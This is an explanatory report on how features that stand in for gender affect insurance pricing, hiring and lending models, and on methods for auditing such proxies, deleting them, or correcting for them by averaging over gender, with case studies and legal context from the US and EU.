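The Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021) forbids insurers from discriminating unfairly by sex, gender identity, gender expression, race and other characteristics. But the test proposed for life insurers covers only race and ethnicity, which insurers would estimate from names and addresses. The test is set out in the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, a draft that Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023) dates to September 2023. Gender appears in the draft only as a factor that insurers may control for.

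The draft sets the gap that triggers the two regressions at five percentage points for approvals and 5% for premiums. But it sets no minimum change in a coefficient before an external variable, such as credit history or shopping habits, counts as unfairly discriminatory. In real data, almost every coefficient moves slightly when a new variable enters the regression, so nearly all external variables would count as unfairly discriminatory if the rule were applied literally. The draft prescribes logistic regression for approvals. It also uses the insurer's approvals and premiums as the outcome, and this version of the test can miss a proxy the model has learned.

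Colorado has not put this test into force. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* reports that the state still had no rules on quantitative testing when it reissued the bulletin on 10 June 2026, so insurers do not have to describe such tests in their annual reports. The wider governance rules do apply, but under the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025), insurers are to look for unfair discrimination "with respect to race".

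New York adopted its guidance on 11 July 2024. According to Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services Adopts AI Guidance* (2024), the state expects insurers to analyse their external data and AI systems for unfair discrimination. Alston & Bird (2024) describe a three-step assessment that insurers must document. In an earlier proposal, from January 2024, the state asked insurers to identify the variables that cause differences between protected classes. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* interprets this as a request that insurers could meet by comparing coefficients, though the proposal did not name that test.

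The same paper found a mistake in how auditors usually calculate the margin of error for the difference between the two coefficients. They add the uncertainties from the two regressions together, as if the regressions used separate samples. But both regressions use the same prices, so most of the uncertainty cancels out when the auditor subtracts one coefficient from the other.

The researchers applied their correction to car insurance quotes from 34 companies in Illinois. They measured how much the coefficient for local claims costs changed when they added an indicator for zip codes where at least half the residents were not white. The corrected margin of error was on average 92% smaller than the one from the usual formula. The change in the coefficient was statistically significant for all 34 companies with the corrected formula, but for none with the usual one. At 16 companies, the coefficient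 also changed by more than 10%, the cut-off the researchers had chosen for flagging a proxy. Since all 34 passed the significance test, which companies they flagged depended only on that cut-off.

The results are stronger evidence about the formula than about the insurers. The regressions used very few variables, and the measure of claims costs was a state-wide statistic that may differ from what each company uses. The results show that drivers in these areas paid more than local claims costs explained, but not which part of an insurer's model was responsible. The quotes also provide no evidence about gender, because all were for the same imaginary customer, a 30-year-old female schoolteacher.

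### Audits that only query the model

An outside auditor often has no access to the code or the training labels, but can submit records and see the results. Feature attribution uses these results to measure how much each input affects the output, for instance by shuffling one column among the applicants and counting how many decisions change. It does not require data on anyone's gender, so it can show that a model relies on rugby but not that rugby is a proxy for gender.

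Attribution can be especially misleading when gender is one of the inputs. In *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016) examined a decision tree trained on the Adult data with sex included. Shuffling the sex column changed almost none of its predictions. The tree could still get the same information from marital status and relationship to the householder, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that sex made no difference.

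Adler and colleagues therefore remove the information about sex from every other column, then query the model again without retraining it. For a number such as years of experience, they give the same value to men and women who have the same rank within their own gender. If the median man has ten years and the median woman has eight, both get nine. For a categorical variable, they adjust the data so that the same share of men and women falls into each category.

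In the rugby example, this audit would delete rugby from 90 men's CVs and add it to 90 women's, so that 22% of each gender are listed as players. If the company interviews only players, its decision would change for those 180 people, or 18% of all applicants. Its decisions would match those of the past employers 50% of the time instead of 53.6%.

On the Adult data, removing the information about sex changed 13% of the tree's predictions. Education shows why the two kinds of audit differ so much, because the dataset records it twice, as a category and as a number. Shuffling the category changed 2% of predictions and shuffling the number changed 8%, but removing the information about education from all the columns changed 35%.

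The indirect audit has two main weaknesses. First, it adjusts the columns one at a time, so it can miss combinations that reveal gender. The title code and the office number each have the same distribution for men and women, so the audit would not alter either, and a model that combines them would appear not to use gender. Second, the results can be erratic if the model predicts poorly. On a German credit dataset, the ranking of features by lost accuracy was mostly noise. Adler and colleagues got steadier results by instead counting how many of the model's predictions changed.

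### Explaining a single decision

A rejected applicant may care more about their own decision than about averages. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) uses logic to find a set of facts about a person that guarantees the decision, whatever the rest of the record contains. The algorithm removes one fact at a time. If any applicant with the remaining facts could get a different decision, it puts the fact back. The result can depend on the order of removal, so one decision may have several explanations.

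Sonna and Grastien then compare the explanation with known rules about real people. In their example, a model rates an applicant called Yahya as a good credit risk. Five facts, none of them his gender, guarantee this rating: his age, his savings, the length of his loan, that he is single and that he is borrowing to buy a car. But according to a rule they drew from the dataset, no single woman borrows for a car, so the explanation can apply only to men. They therefore count the decision as proxy discrimination.

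Such an explanation does not prove that a woman would have fared worse. Sonna and Grastien then looked for a female counterpart and found that a woman who was not single and had the same age group, savings and loan length as Yahya would also get a good rating. They therefore judged the decision fair. That judgement depends on the two being equally creditworthy, which logic alone cannot establish.

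The method depends heavily on its rules. A combination that is missing from a small dataset may be common elsewhere, and the paper's appendix discusses the case of a single woman borrowing for a car. The method also counts an explanation as a proxy only if it reveals gender with certainty. If a company interviews someone because they play rugby, and that explanation applies to 200 men and 20 women, it does not count as a proxy. So far Sonna and Grastien have shown only that the approach works on a very small neural network with ten yes-or-no features.

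### What each method requires and can prove

| Method | What the auditor needs | What a positive result shows | What a negative result can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code search | Code, records, gender labels | One step both reveals gender and changes decisions | Many weak proxies in different parts of the code |
| Search of a linear model | Weights, records, gender labels | A combination of weighted features does both (after a check for false alarms) | Only proxies below the thresholds |
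| Coefficient comparison | Records, outcomes, gender labels | In a linear regression, the feature partly stood in for gender | Combinations, and proxies the model has learned if the outcome is its own output |
| Feature attribution | Queries, records | The output depends on the feature | Features whose information is also in other columns |
| Indirect-influence audit | Queries, records, gender labels | The output depends on differences between men and women in the features | Combinations of features |
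| Logical explanation | The model as logical formulas, rules that mention gender | The facts behind one decision fit only one gender | Imperfect proxies, such as rugby |

A positive result from any of these methods does not show whether the model's use of this information is justified, as it might be when a fire service tests applicants' strength.

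## Deleting gender and the features that reveal it

The simplest remedy for a gender gap is to delete information. A company can delete the gender column, which is the plainest form of fairness through unawareness. It can also delete the features that reveal gender, or keep them and alter their values.

In the rugby example, a model given gender reproduces the whole 20-point gap. Deleting the gender column reduces the gap to 12.5 points if the CVs contain five independent clues like rugby. The company can then delete the clues one at a time.

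| Clues left on the CVs | Gap in average scores |
|---|---|
| 5 | 12.5 points |
| 4 | 11.1 points |
| 3 | 9.3 points |
| 2 | 6.9 points |
| 1 | 3.8 points |
| 0 | 0 points |

Deleting the first clue removes only 1.4 points, because the other four still identify most of the same men, while deleting the last one removes 3.8 points. A company that deletes only one or two obvious proxies will see little change.

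Deletion also lowers measured accuracy. If rugby is the only clue to gender, a model with gender correctly predicts 60% of the old employers' decisions, a model with rugby alone predicts 53.6%, and a model with neither predicts 50%. Here the model loses only its ability to copy the employers' preference for men. The loss is more serious when the label measures the outcome well, as insurance claims usually do.

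### Deleting only the gender column

From 21 December 2012, European insurers could no longer use gender to set premiums for new contracts, following the Court of Justice's ruling in *Test-Achats* on 1 March 2011. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) let insurers keep factors that correlate with gender if they are "true risk factors in their own right". An insurer may charge more for a powerful engine, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars, but may not base car insurance premiums on the driver's size or weight. The law firm Pinsent Masons gave shoe size as another unlawful proxy for gender. It also warned that charging builders more could be indirect discrimination, because most builders are men.

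Even a true risk factor can become a proxy for gender once gender is removed. Suppose a large engine raises the cost of claims by half, from £600 to £900 for men and from £400 to £600 for women. Men make up 80% of the people who drive cars with large engines and 40% of those who drive cars with small ones. An insurer that cannot use gender will charge drivers the average cost for their engine size, which is £840 for large engines and £480 for small ones. A large engine now raises the premium by 75%, although it raises the cost of claims by only 50% for both men and women.

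If half the cars have large engines, men used to pay £350 more than women on average and now pay £150 more. If the insurer had kept the increase for a large engine at 50% and collected the same total, the gap would be £110. The other £40 arises because engine size is a proxy for gender.

Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014), in *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, made a similar comparison with about 37,000 policies from a German car insurer. They calculated premiums without gender and compared them with a benchmark that kept the other factors from standing in for gender. The two were very close for most drivers but differed significantly for young and old drivers, and most of all for young women. One possible reason is engine power, which averaged 78 kilowatts for men aged 21 to 25 and 59 for women of that age. The policies dated from 2011,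 before the ban began, so the results are predictions of its effect.

UK prices after the ban are hard to interpret. Uswitch (2013), a price comparison site, used quotes for over 20,000 drivers and found that the gap between men's and women's premiums shrank from 14% to 2% within a month. Another comparison site, comparethemarket, put the gap at almost 20% in January 2013 and 27% in the summer of 2017, according to *Men pay 27% more for car insurance despite EU gender rules*. The two estimates for early 2013, 2% and almost 20%, are too far apart to describe the same group of drivers. Both sites also compared average prices for women and men, who may differ in their cars, mileage and claims, so a remaining gap doesn't prove that insurers were using proxies.

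The estimates for young women are somewhat more consistent. Uswitch found that premiums rose by 50% for women aged 17 and 18, and an index from the motoring organisation AA showed a rise of about 12% for women aged 17 to 22. Newcastle University (2016) cites a study by another comparison site, GoCompare, in which women aged 17 to 20 were the only group whose premiums rose, and by just £9. But premiums were falling across the market for other reasons, which may have hidden part of the effect.

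*Gender Neutral Pricing and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) provides stronger evidence because it compares California, which introduced a similar ban, with other states. It reports that the ban reduced the price gap between men and women by 6 percentage points, lowering premiums for young men and raising them for young women.

It is less clear whether occupation replaced gender in the UK. The credit rating agency Fitch argued that it had not, according to Actuarial Post's *Occupation not a proxy for gender in UK motor insurance*. Fitch cited a 2011 survey in which harbour pilots, most of them men, received lower quotes than nurses, most of them women. But insurers could still use gender in 2011, so they did not need a substitute. A better test would compare the weight the same insurer gave to occupation before and after December 2012.

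### Equal treatment of people with equal records

In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Goldman Sachs issued the card and decided who received credit. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes the inquiry that followed, which covered nearly 400,000 New York applicants.

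The investigators found no unlawful discrimination. They concluded that the bank's model did not consider sex, and that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. For each person who had complained to the regulator, the bank could point to factors such as credit score, debts, income or missed payments. Couples who shared their money often had different credit records, for instance because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

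This is good evidence that the bank did not hold women to a different standard, but much weaker evidence that deleting gender had removed its influence. The gender-blind model in the rugby example would pass the same test, even though men still average 3.8 points more. Any gender-blind model will pass if the investigators compare only people who match on everything the model uses.

The New York State Department of Financial Services did not publish overall approval rates or average credit limits for women and men, so outsiders cannot tell how large the gap was. The department acknowledged that income, assets and credit history often reflect past discrimination by race and gender, and that lenders may still legally use them.

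### Deleting the obvious proxies as well

Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool takes a list of people from an advertiser and finds other users who resemble them. After a lawsuit by the National Fair Housing Alliance and others, Facebook agreed in March 2019 to build a separate version, called Special Ad Audiences, for housing, credit and job adverts. It ignored gender, age, relationship status, school, zip code, religious and political views, and the "interested in" field. It could still use a person's profession, field of study and online behaviour.

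In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) compared the two tools and found that deleting eight fields barely reduced the gender imbalance in who saw an advert. They uploaded lists of 10,000 New York voters with different shares of men, used each tool to build an audience from each list, and showed both audiences the same advert for Google's search engine. When the list contained only women, women made up 96.1% of the people who saw the advert through the ordinary tool and 91.2% through the version without gender. When the list contained only men, the shares of men were over 99% and over 95% respectively.

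The researchers then acted as an employer who wants more people like its current staff. They generated about 12 million possible email addresses for Facebook staff, 11,000 of which matched real users, and built a Special Ad audience from them. Men made up 88% of the people in that audience who saw the job advert. When they built the audience from random American phone numbers instead, men made up 54%.

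These figures describe who saw the adverts, which also depends on how Facebook delivers them. Even when the list was half men, about 70% of the people in the ordinary audience who saw the advert were men. Within a single Special Ad audience built from random users, 72% of the people who saw an advert for supermarket jobs were women, while 66% of those who saw one for jobs in artificial intelligence were men. The effect of delivery does not undermine the comparison between the tools, because both used the same advert, but repairing the audience tool alone would not have balanced the results. Sapiezynski and colleagues had no access to Facebook's code, so they could not tell which of the remaining features revealed gender.

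In June 2022, the US Justice Department reached a settlement that required Meta, Facebook's parent company, to stop using the tool for housing adverts by the end of that year. Meta also had to build a system to reduce differences by race, ethnicity and sex between the users an advertiser targets and the users who see the advert. A court would oversee the system until 27 June 2026. Because the system acts on these differences directly, it does not rely on Meta finding and deleting every proxy.

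### Deleting words from 709,000 CVs

Signs of gender are harder to remove from free text than from a profile, because almost any word can be a clue. Amazon's engineers neutralised only particular terms in their recruiting tool. In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) tested how much gender information can be removed by deleting words.

The researchers had 709,000 CVs from applicants to eight American IT firms, with each applicant's self-reported gender and a record of whether the firm called the person back. To avoid just measuring which jobs women and men apply for, they paired each man's CV with a woman's where they could. The two applicants had to have the same degree level and field of study, similar skills, and no more than two years' difference in experience. This produced 174,000 pairs.

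They then deleted more and more from the CVs and measured how well a classifier could still predict gender. Each row of the table includes the deletions from the rows above it and adds another.

| Deleted from the CVs | AUC, word-based classifier | AUC, BigBird |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | |
| Names, email addresses, web links | 0.78 | |
| Gendered words, such as "waitress" | 0.75 | |
| Hobbies | 0.75 | 0.82 |
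| 1,000 most revealing words | | 0.78 |
| 5,000 most revealing words | | 0.76 |
| 10,000 most revealing words | | 0.72 |
| 20,000 most revealing words | | 0.64 |
| 40,000 most revealing words | | 0.54 |

The word-based classifier had an AUC of 0.88 before the researchers paired the CVs, so differences in qualifications and skills explained little of its success. Of the early steps, deleting names and other identifiers made the largest difference. Deleting hobbies made almost none, even though hobbies are among the easiest proxies to recognise.

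The word-based classifier gives each word a weight and ignores word order. BigBird, a language model for long documents, also uses context. On the same CVs, without names, gendered words or hobbies, BigBird achieved an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.75 for the word-based classifier. An employer that checked its anonymised CVs with the simpler classifier would therefore underestimate how much a more advanced screening model could learn about gender from them.

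The lists of words to delete were also incomplete. The researchers took their list of hobbies from Wikipedia and drew up a list of about 30 gendered words. The strongest clues that remained included "ballet", "actress", "lady" and "Wellesley" (a women's college) for women, and "brother", "scout" and "sergeant" for men. Others were less obvious, such as "collaboratively" for women and "safely" for men. Some, such as "receptionist" and "forklift", described the applicant's work, so deleting them also removes information that a recruiter might need.

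To measure how the deletions affected screening, Parasurama and Sedoc trained another BigBird model to predict who would get a callback. Its performance held up until the AUC for predicting gender had fallen to about 0.7, close to the level after deleting 10,000 words. Deleting more words made its predictions worse. After 40,000 deletions, gender was almost impossible to predict, but the screening model was useless.

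Lowering the gender classifier's AUC from 0.82 to about 0.7 is worthwhile. If the classifier's scores follow bell curves of equal width for women and men, the multiplication rule from the rugby example gives a rough estimate of the benefit. A model trained on labels with a 20-point gap would reproduce about 6 points of it at an AUC of 0.82 and about 3 points at 0.72. Deleting the words would roughly halve the reproduced gap without making the screening model less accurate.

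The true benefit is probably smaller than the lower AUCs in the table suggest, because Parasurama and Sedoc deleted the revealing words only from the test CVs and did not retrain BigBird on shortened ones. A retrained classifier could have learned to use other clues to gender. A company's screening model could do the same if it were trained on shortened CVs.

The loss of accuracy may be smaller too. The screening model seems to have been trained on fuller CVs than those in the test, so retraining might have restored some of its performance. Its labels were also the firms' own decisions. If recruiters favoured men, the model lost some accuracy simply because it copied that bias less closely.

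The researchers also tried word embeddings from which earlier researchers had removed a "gender direction", but this reduced the AUC only from 0.68 to 0.67. Parasurama and Sedoc (2022), in *Gendered Language in Resumes and its Implications for Algorithmic Bias in Hiring*, found that the words that predict an applicant's gender are only weakly related to that direction. Many of these words are not "masculine" or "feminine" in the usual sense.

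### Anonymous CVs and human readers

Employers also remove names from CVs that people will read. In a French trial, the public employment service randomly sent participating firms either ordinary or anonymous CVs. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015), in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, found that anonymity made these firms less likely to interview and hire minority candidates, who included immigrants, their children and residents of deprived neighbourhoods.

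They offer two explanations. First, firms chose whether to take part, and those that did may have already been treating minority candidates relatively well. Second, anonymity hid the context for weaknesses on a CV. A recruiter who knows a candidate comes from a disadvantaged background may be more forgiving about a patchy work history.

The main result concerns minority candidates, so it does not show how anonymity affects women. But something similar could happen with career breaks. If an employer deletes every mention of children, a mother's two years at home become an unexplained gap. A sympathetic reader no longer knows to excuse it, though a hostile reader also loses a reason to reject her.

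### Altering a feature instead of deleting it

The simplest way to keep a feature that reveals gender but also predicts the outcome is to make it less detailed. Sharma gives the example of a lender whose data on the length of people's credit histories reveal their age. The lender could trim the longest histories so that the feature no longer singles out older people but still helps predict whether people repay.

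Sharma's adjuster makes this kind of change automatically. It calculates a correction for each person from that person's other features, leaving out any that are proxies themselves:

adjusted value = original value + g(other features)

Here g is a model that the company trains in advance to reduce the highest share of the protected group in any region of the adjusted feature, which is the quantity that Sharma's proxy test measures. Training also penalises large corrections, so that the feature keeps most of its original information. For example, if very few women in the data have more than 20 years of experience, g might add years for applicants whose other features resemble women's, until no range of values belongs mainly to men. The company needs records of gender to train g but not to use it.

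Sharma tested the method on artificial data in which 20% of people belonged to the protected group. Before adjustment, the group made up 95% of people in the most revealing region of the strongest proxy. A version of the adjuster based on a neural network reduced this to 40%, and one based on decision trees reduced it to 27%. All the features that had failed the proxy test at a Bayes factor of 19 passed after adjustment.

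When these proxies were strongly predictive, including them unaltered raised the final model's AUC by 0.042 to 0.051. The adjusted versions kept 68% to 90% of that gain, while deletion would have lost all of it. Adding random noise could hide the group equally well, but it reduced accuracy more. For weakly predictive proxies, the adjusted versions kept 39% to 137% of the gain, but these percentages mean little because the original gain was at most 0.012.

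The only test of the adjuster on real data concerned education and race, not gender. Among Californians in a census survey, low education was a weak proxy for being in the category "some other race". Deleting education reduced the AUC of an income-prediction model from 0.896 to 0.887. The neural-network adjuster preserved between 51% and 89% of the AUC lost by deletion, in all but its mildest setting.

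Combinations of features can still reveal the group after adjustment, which is also a limit of Sharma's proxy test. The final model receives both the adjusted value and the other features that the adjuster used to calculate the correction. A flexible enough model could therefore learn the correction, subtract it and recover the original value. Together, the features contain exactly as much information about gender as they did before.

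This also helps explain why so much accuracy remains. The adjuster may help a company comply with a rule against individual proxies, but it doesn't guarantee that the gap in scores will shrink. Sharma recommends also checking for differences in outcomes, and notes that it is legally unsettled whether companies may use demographic data to train such a tool.

### When deletion works

Deletion works best when a dataset contains few proxies and they have no bearing on the task. If rugby is the only clue to gender on the CVs, deleting both rugby and gender removes the whole gap without losing useful information. A short application form with a test result and a list of required qualifications may come close to this case. An employer should still train a new classifier to check whether the remaining data can predict gender.

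Deleting features that reveal gender fails when many features carry the same information, as they did on Facebook and in the CVs. It is also a poor remedy when a feature is partly relevant. If rugby players were slightly better employees, deleting rugby would discard that information along with the proxy. Deletion also cannot correct a feature that measures women less well than men, as years of experience did in Reid and O'Callaghan's simulation.

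With free text, an employer may do better to keep only the skills and qualifications that the job requires than to delete words that reveal gender, because nobody then has to anticipate words like "collaboratively". Parasurama and Sedoc point out that this also loses useful information from the rest of the CV. The skills can reveal gender too, but the job at least requires them.

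## Keeping gender in training so that proxies do not replace it

In the rugby example, a model stops relying on rugby if gender is in its training data, because it can attribute the difference in hiring rates to gender. The company then needs a way to stop gender from affecting the scores of new applicants.

*Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposed such a method for models that set prices or decide who is eligible. *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) developed it for insurers.

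### The averaging formula

The company trains a model on all the features and gender. For each new applicant, it then calculates two predictions, one as if the applicant were a man and one as if the applicant were a woman, and averages them:

score(x) = w × μ(x, man) + (1 − w) × μ(x, woman)

Here x stands for the applicant's features, μ is the trained model's prediction, and w is a weight, usually the share of men in the data. The weight is the same for every applicant, so the company does not need to know a new applicant's gender.

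A gender-blind model's score is also an average of these two predictions, but with different weights:

blind score(x) = P(man | x) × μ(x, man) + P(woman | x) × μ(x, woman)

*A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022), by Lindholm's team, explains that a blind model implicitly infers gender through P(man | x), the probability that a person with features x is a man. Fixed weights remove this inference because they do not depend on the features.

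In the rugby example, a model given gender predicts 60% for men and 40% for women, whether or not they play. For players, the blind model weights these predictions by 0.909 and 0.091, which gives 58.2%. For non-players, the weights are 0.385 and 0.615, which gives 47.7%. If both weights are fixed at one half, everyone scores 50%. The result is the same with five clues like rugby, and the company does not have to find or delete any of them.

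The method is even simpler for a linear regression. The company trains the model with gender and then enters the average value of gender for everybody. Pope and Sydnor found that this can eliminate proxy effects while keeping accuracy that a company would lose by banning the contentious features.

The formula works only if the model can separate the effect of gender from the effects of the other features. In the rugby example, the prediction for women who play depends on 20 people. If no women played, the model's estimate of how employers would have treated one who did would be a guess. The method is therefore least reliable for the strongest proxies, such as "wife" in the census data. It can also fail with a learner such as ridge regression, which may keep using rugby even when gender is available.

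### Removing a proxy can cost women money

The car insurance example from the previous section shows that women do not always gain from the method. In that example, the blind insurer charged 75% more for a large engine, although having a large engine raised claims by only 50%.

Men make up 60% of these drivers. With w = 0.6, the formula gives premiums of £780 for a large engine (0.6 × £900 + 0.4 × £600) and £520 for a small one (0.6 × £600 + 0.4 × £400), which restores the correct 50% difference. But the average premium is then £650, which is less than the average claim of £660. Lindholm and colleagues therefore allow other fixed weights. With w = 0.64, the premiums are £792 and £528, and the insurer breaks even.

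The gap between men's and women's average premiums falls from £150 to the £110 calculated earlier. Women's average premium rises from £570 to £594, because women cost less to insure and the blind model had been giving them part of that saving by using engine size as a proxy for gender. Someone who wants to end proxy discrimination should accept this result, but someone who mainly wants cheaper insurance for women may not.

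### The gap that remains

The remaining £110 arises because more men drive cars with large engines, which cost more to insure whatever the driver's gender. The formula leaves such gaps in place. In the earlier variant of the rugby example, where employers hired players 5 percentage points more often than non-players of the same gender, the formula would give players 55% and non-players 50%. Men would average 52.0% and women 50.2%, a gap of 1.8 points compared with 5.6 for the blind model. The formula removes only the effect of gender, so it would preserve this gap even if the employers just liked rugby players.

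Lindholm's team built an artificial example of this kind in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022). The expected claim depends on a single feature that is weakly correlated with a protected attribute. Knowing the attribute would not make the price more accurate, so there is no proxy discrimination. Yet the price violates three popular definitions of fairness, including statistical parity, which requires prices to have the same distribution in every group.

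The team thinks statistical parity may be too restrictive for insurance. It would stop an insurer from using a feature that correlated with gender among its customers, even if a competitor could use the same feature because its customers showed no such correlation. This objection is reasonable where the feature measures a real cost, but weaker in hiring, where the outcome is often somebody's opinion.

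A company can also undo the correction after the model has run. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* cites research showing that insurers' later adjustments for customer demand can make prices unfair even when the cost estimates were fair.

### When the same record means different things

Sometimes a model needs a person's gender to interpret the other features correctly. In Reid and O'Callaghan's hiring simulation, including gender let the model correct for women's shorter experience. Google PAIR's explanation of hidden bias gives a similar example about income, in which an interviewer overrates students from rich families, and a model given each student's household income learns to correct for this.

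Anton Ovchinnikov, who studies lending algorithms, gives an example in INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*. A woman with three years of work experience is as likely to repay a loan as a man with five. A model that is not given applicants' gender must treat everyone with three years of experience alike, and most past borrowers were men.

Suppose a lender rejects anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 10%. Suppose also that 80% of its past borrowers with three years of experience were men, and that 12% of these men and 7% of the women defaulted. If the lender's model is given gender, the lender approves women with three years of experience and rejects men with the same experience. If the model is not given gender, it estimates a risk of 11% for both (0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 7), so the lender rejects them all.

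The averaging formula does not help these women. If men also make up 80% of all borrowers, the formula still gives 11%. To approve the women and reject the men, the lender must use each applicant's gender when it makes the decision.

### A simulation of three legal regimes

Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*. They used public data from Home Credit, an international consumer lender, on more than 300,000 borrowers with non-mortgage loans. They trained models to predict defaults and simulated a lender's decisions under three regimes.

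| Example | May the lender collect gender? | May the lending model use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Yes | Yes |
| European Union | Yes | No |
| United States | No | No |

Excluding gender increased discrimination by a factor of nearly 2.8 and reduced profit by about 0.25%, because the lender turned away women who would have repaid. In one simulation described in Smith School of Business' *AI Bias*, letting the lender use gender reduced women's rejection rates by 30% to 50% and left men's unchanged.

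The factor of 2.8 is harder to interpret than the rejection rates. The researchers compared positive predictive values, here the share of approved applicants of each gender who repay. If approved women repay more often than approved men, the lender may have held women to a stricter standard. But the shares can also differ when the standard is the same. If most women have a default risk near 2% and most men a default risk near 8%, a lender that approves everyone below 10% will have a lower default rate among women.

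In a traditional statistical model, the harm came from omitted variable bias, as in the rugby example. In the machine-learning models, excluding gender also changed which features the researchers constructed and selected. *Why Talking about ethics is not enough* (de Oliveira and Ruiz, 2021) reports from an earlier version of the study that features relying on gender were on average 19 times more important for women than for men. Even so, the machine-learning models discriminated less than logistic regression and were more profitable.

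Kelley and colleagues also tested ways to reduce discrimination without giving the lending model an applicant's recorded gender. The figures below come from the earlier version.

| Method | Change in discrimination | Change in average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Remove men from the training data to balance it | −9% | −0.06% |
| Add women to the training data to balance it | −3% | +0.04% |
| Use gender only to choose the model's settings | −25% | −0.11% |
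| Predict gender from other features and use the prediction | −62% | +0.01% |

Balancing the data changes how much weight the blind model implicitly gives to men and women. In the invented example, equal numbers of each would lower the estimated risk for applicants with three years of experience to 9.5%, so the lender would approve them all. The women would gain, but the lender would also approve men with a 12% risk of default.

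The most effective method deliberately uses proxies for gender. A lender that operates in several countries could train a gender classifier in those where it may collect gender, then use the classifier in those where it may not. Ovchinnikov reports an accuracy of up to 91%, and the method was later estimated to reduce discrimination by almost 70% and increase profit by 0.15%. Some women would still be denied loans because the classifier misclassified them, and de Oliveira and Ruiz note that American law prohibits the method.

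### An audit of actual loans

Kelley and colleagues simulated a lender's decisions. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) examined 79,251 three-year loans that an American online platform made in 2019. They had every feature the platform's model used, but had to estimate borrowers' gender from first names.

Loans to women earned an annual return of 9.1%, compared with 8.3% for loans to men. If the platform had priced risk accurately, the returns should have been similar. The platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, but men were the riskier group, so this would have led to higher returns on loans to men. Differences in how women and men shopped for loans did not explain the gap either.

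The platform withheld its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained a gender-blind model on the same features. The model estimated men's risk accurately but slightly overestimated women's. The platform appears to make the same error in its pricing, because women defaulted less often than men who paid the same interest rate.

A model that also received gender and race corrected the estimates. Under this model, the approval rate would rise by 1.5 percentage points for women and fall by half a point for men. Men's average interest rate would rise by 0.3 points. Overall accuracy barely changed, with AUC rising from 0.665 to 0.667, so a lender that looked only at accuracy would have seen little reason to include gender.

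The same correction would reduce approvals for Black borrowers by three points and raise their interest rates by 0.8 points, because the blind model underestimated their risk. Adding a protected attribute makes estimates more accurate for each group, but it does not always help the disadvantaged group.

Keeping gender in training also does not help when the labels are biased, as in the rugby example, where a model given gender reproduces the whole gap. Repayment is a more objective outcome than a past employer's decision, so the case for using gender is stronger in lending than in hiring.

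Another option is to train separate models for women and men. Chioda, Gertler and colleagues (2024) found in *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History* that this made a Mexican lender's allocation of credit fairer without substantively affecting predictive performance.

### The applicants with long hair

Some methods use gender in training to make women's and men's selection rates more equal, but do not give it to the finished model. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, showed how this can go wrong. They generated 2,000 hiring records in which men had 11 years of work experience on average and women had 5. Women also had longer hair, but past employers had hired people only for their experience.

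The researchers then trained a model with a method that penalises differences between the groups. The model nearly equalised the hiring rates by favouring long hair. Some men with little experience gained a job because they had long hair, while several women with at least 12 years of experience lost one because they had short hair.

The model could not raise women's scores directly, so it raised the scores of people who resembled women. The averaging formula would have given hair no weight, because gender made no difference to hiring once experience was known. It would also have left the gap in hiring rates in place, because women had less experience.

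Lipton and colleagues found the same pattern in about 9,000 applications to a master's programme in computer science. They simulated past discrimination by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features predicted gender only weakly, with an AUC of 0.59. When the researchers applied the equalising method, 43 applicants in the test half of the data lost their places, including five women whose other features resembled men's, and many of those who gained places were men whose features resembled women's.

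The method harmed few women, but it raised women's admission rate only from 71.4% of men's to 77.6%, and could not raise it further. Setting different thresholds for women and men raised the rate to 78.3% of men's with the same accuracy, and to nearly 100% with less than one percentage point of additional error. The researchers also proved that no blind model can be more accurate than the best pair of thresholds that selects the same shares of women and men.

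Separate thresholds also keep the ranking within each gender, so a woman never loses her place to a less qualified woman with longer hair. But they openly treat women and men differently, and the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cut-off scores by sex on employment tests.

A blind model may formally avoid that rule while doing much the same thing. If the features reveal gender completely, it can reproduce any decision that a model given gender would make. Companies would have a reason to collect irrelevant features such as hair length, because these help the model equalise the rates.

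### The legal room for using gender

The averaging formula requires gender only for training, but correcting a person's risk estimate requires it when the decision is made. Both are difficult in American consumer credit. Outside mortgages, lenders generally may not collect applicants' gender, and Coots and colleagues say that using it in the lending model would be disparate treatment. Lenders can estimate gender from names for an audit, but it is unsettled whether they may train a model on those estimates.

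Coots and colleagues also argued that overpricing women's loans could be disparate impact, which would expose a lender to liability whether or not it used gender. They wrote before the CFPB removed the effects test for disparate impact from its credit regulation in 2026. Unless courts reject that change, a lender that unintentionally overestimates women's risk is less exposed to liability under federal law than one that uses gender to correct the estimate.

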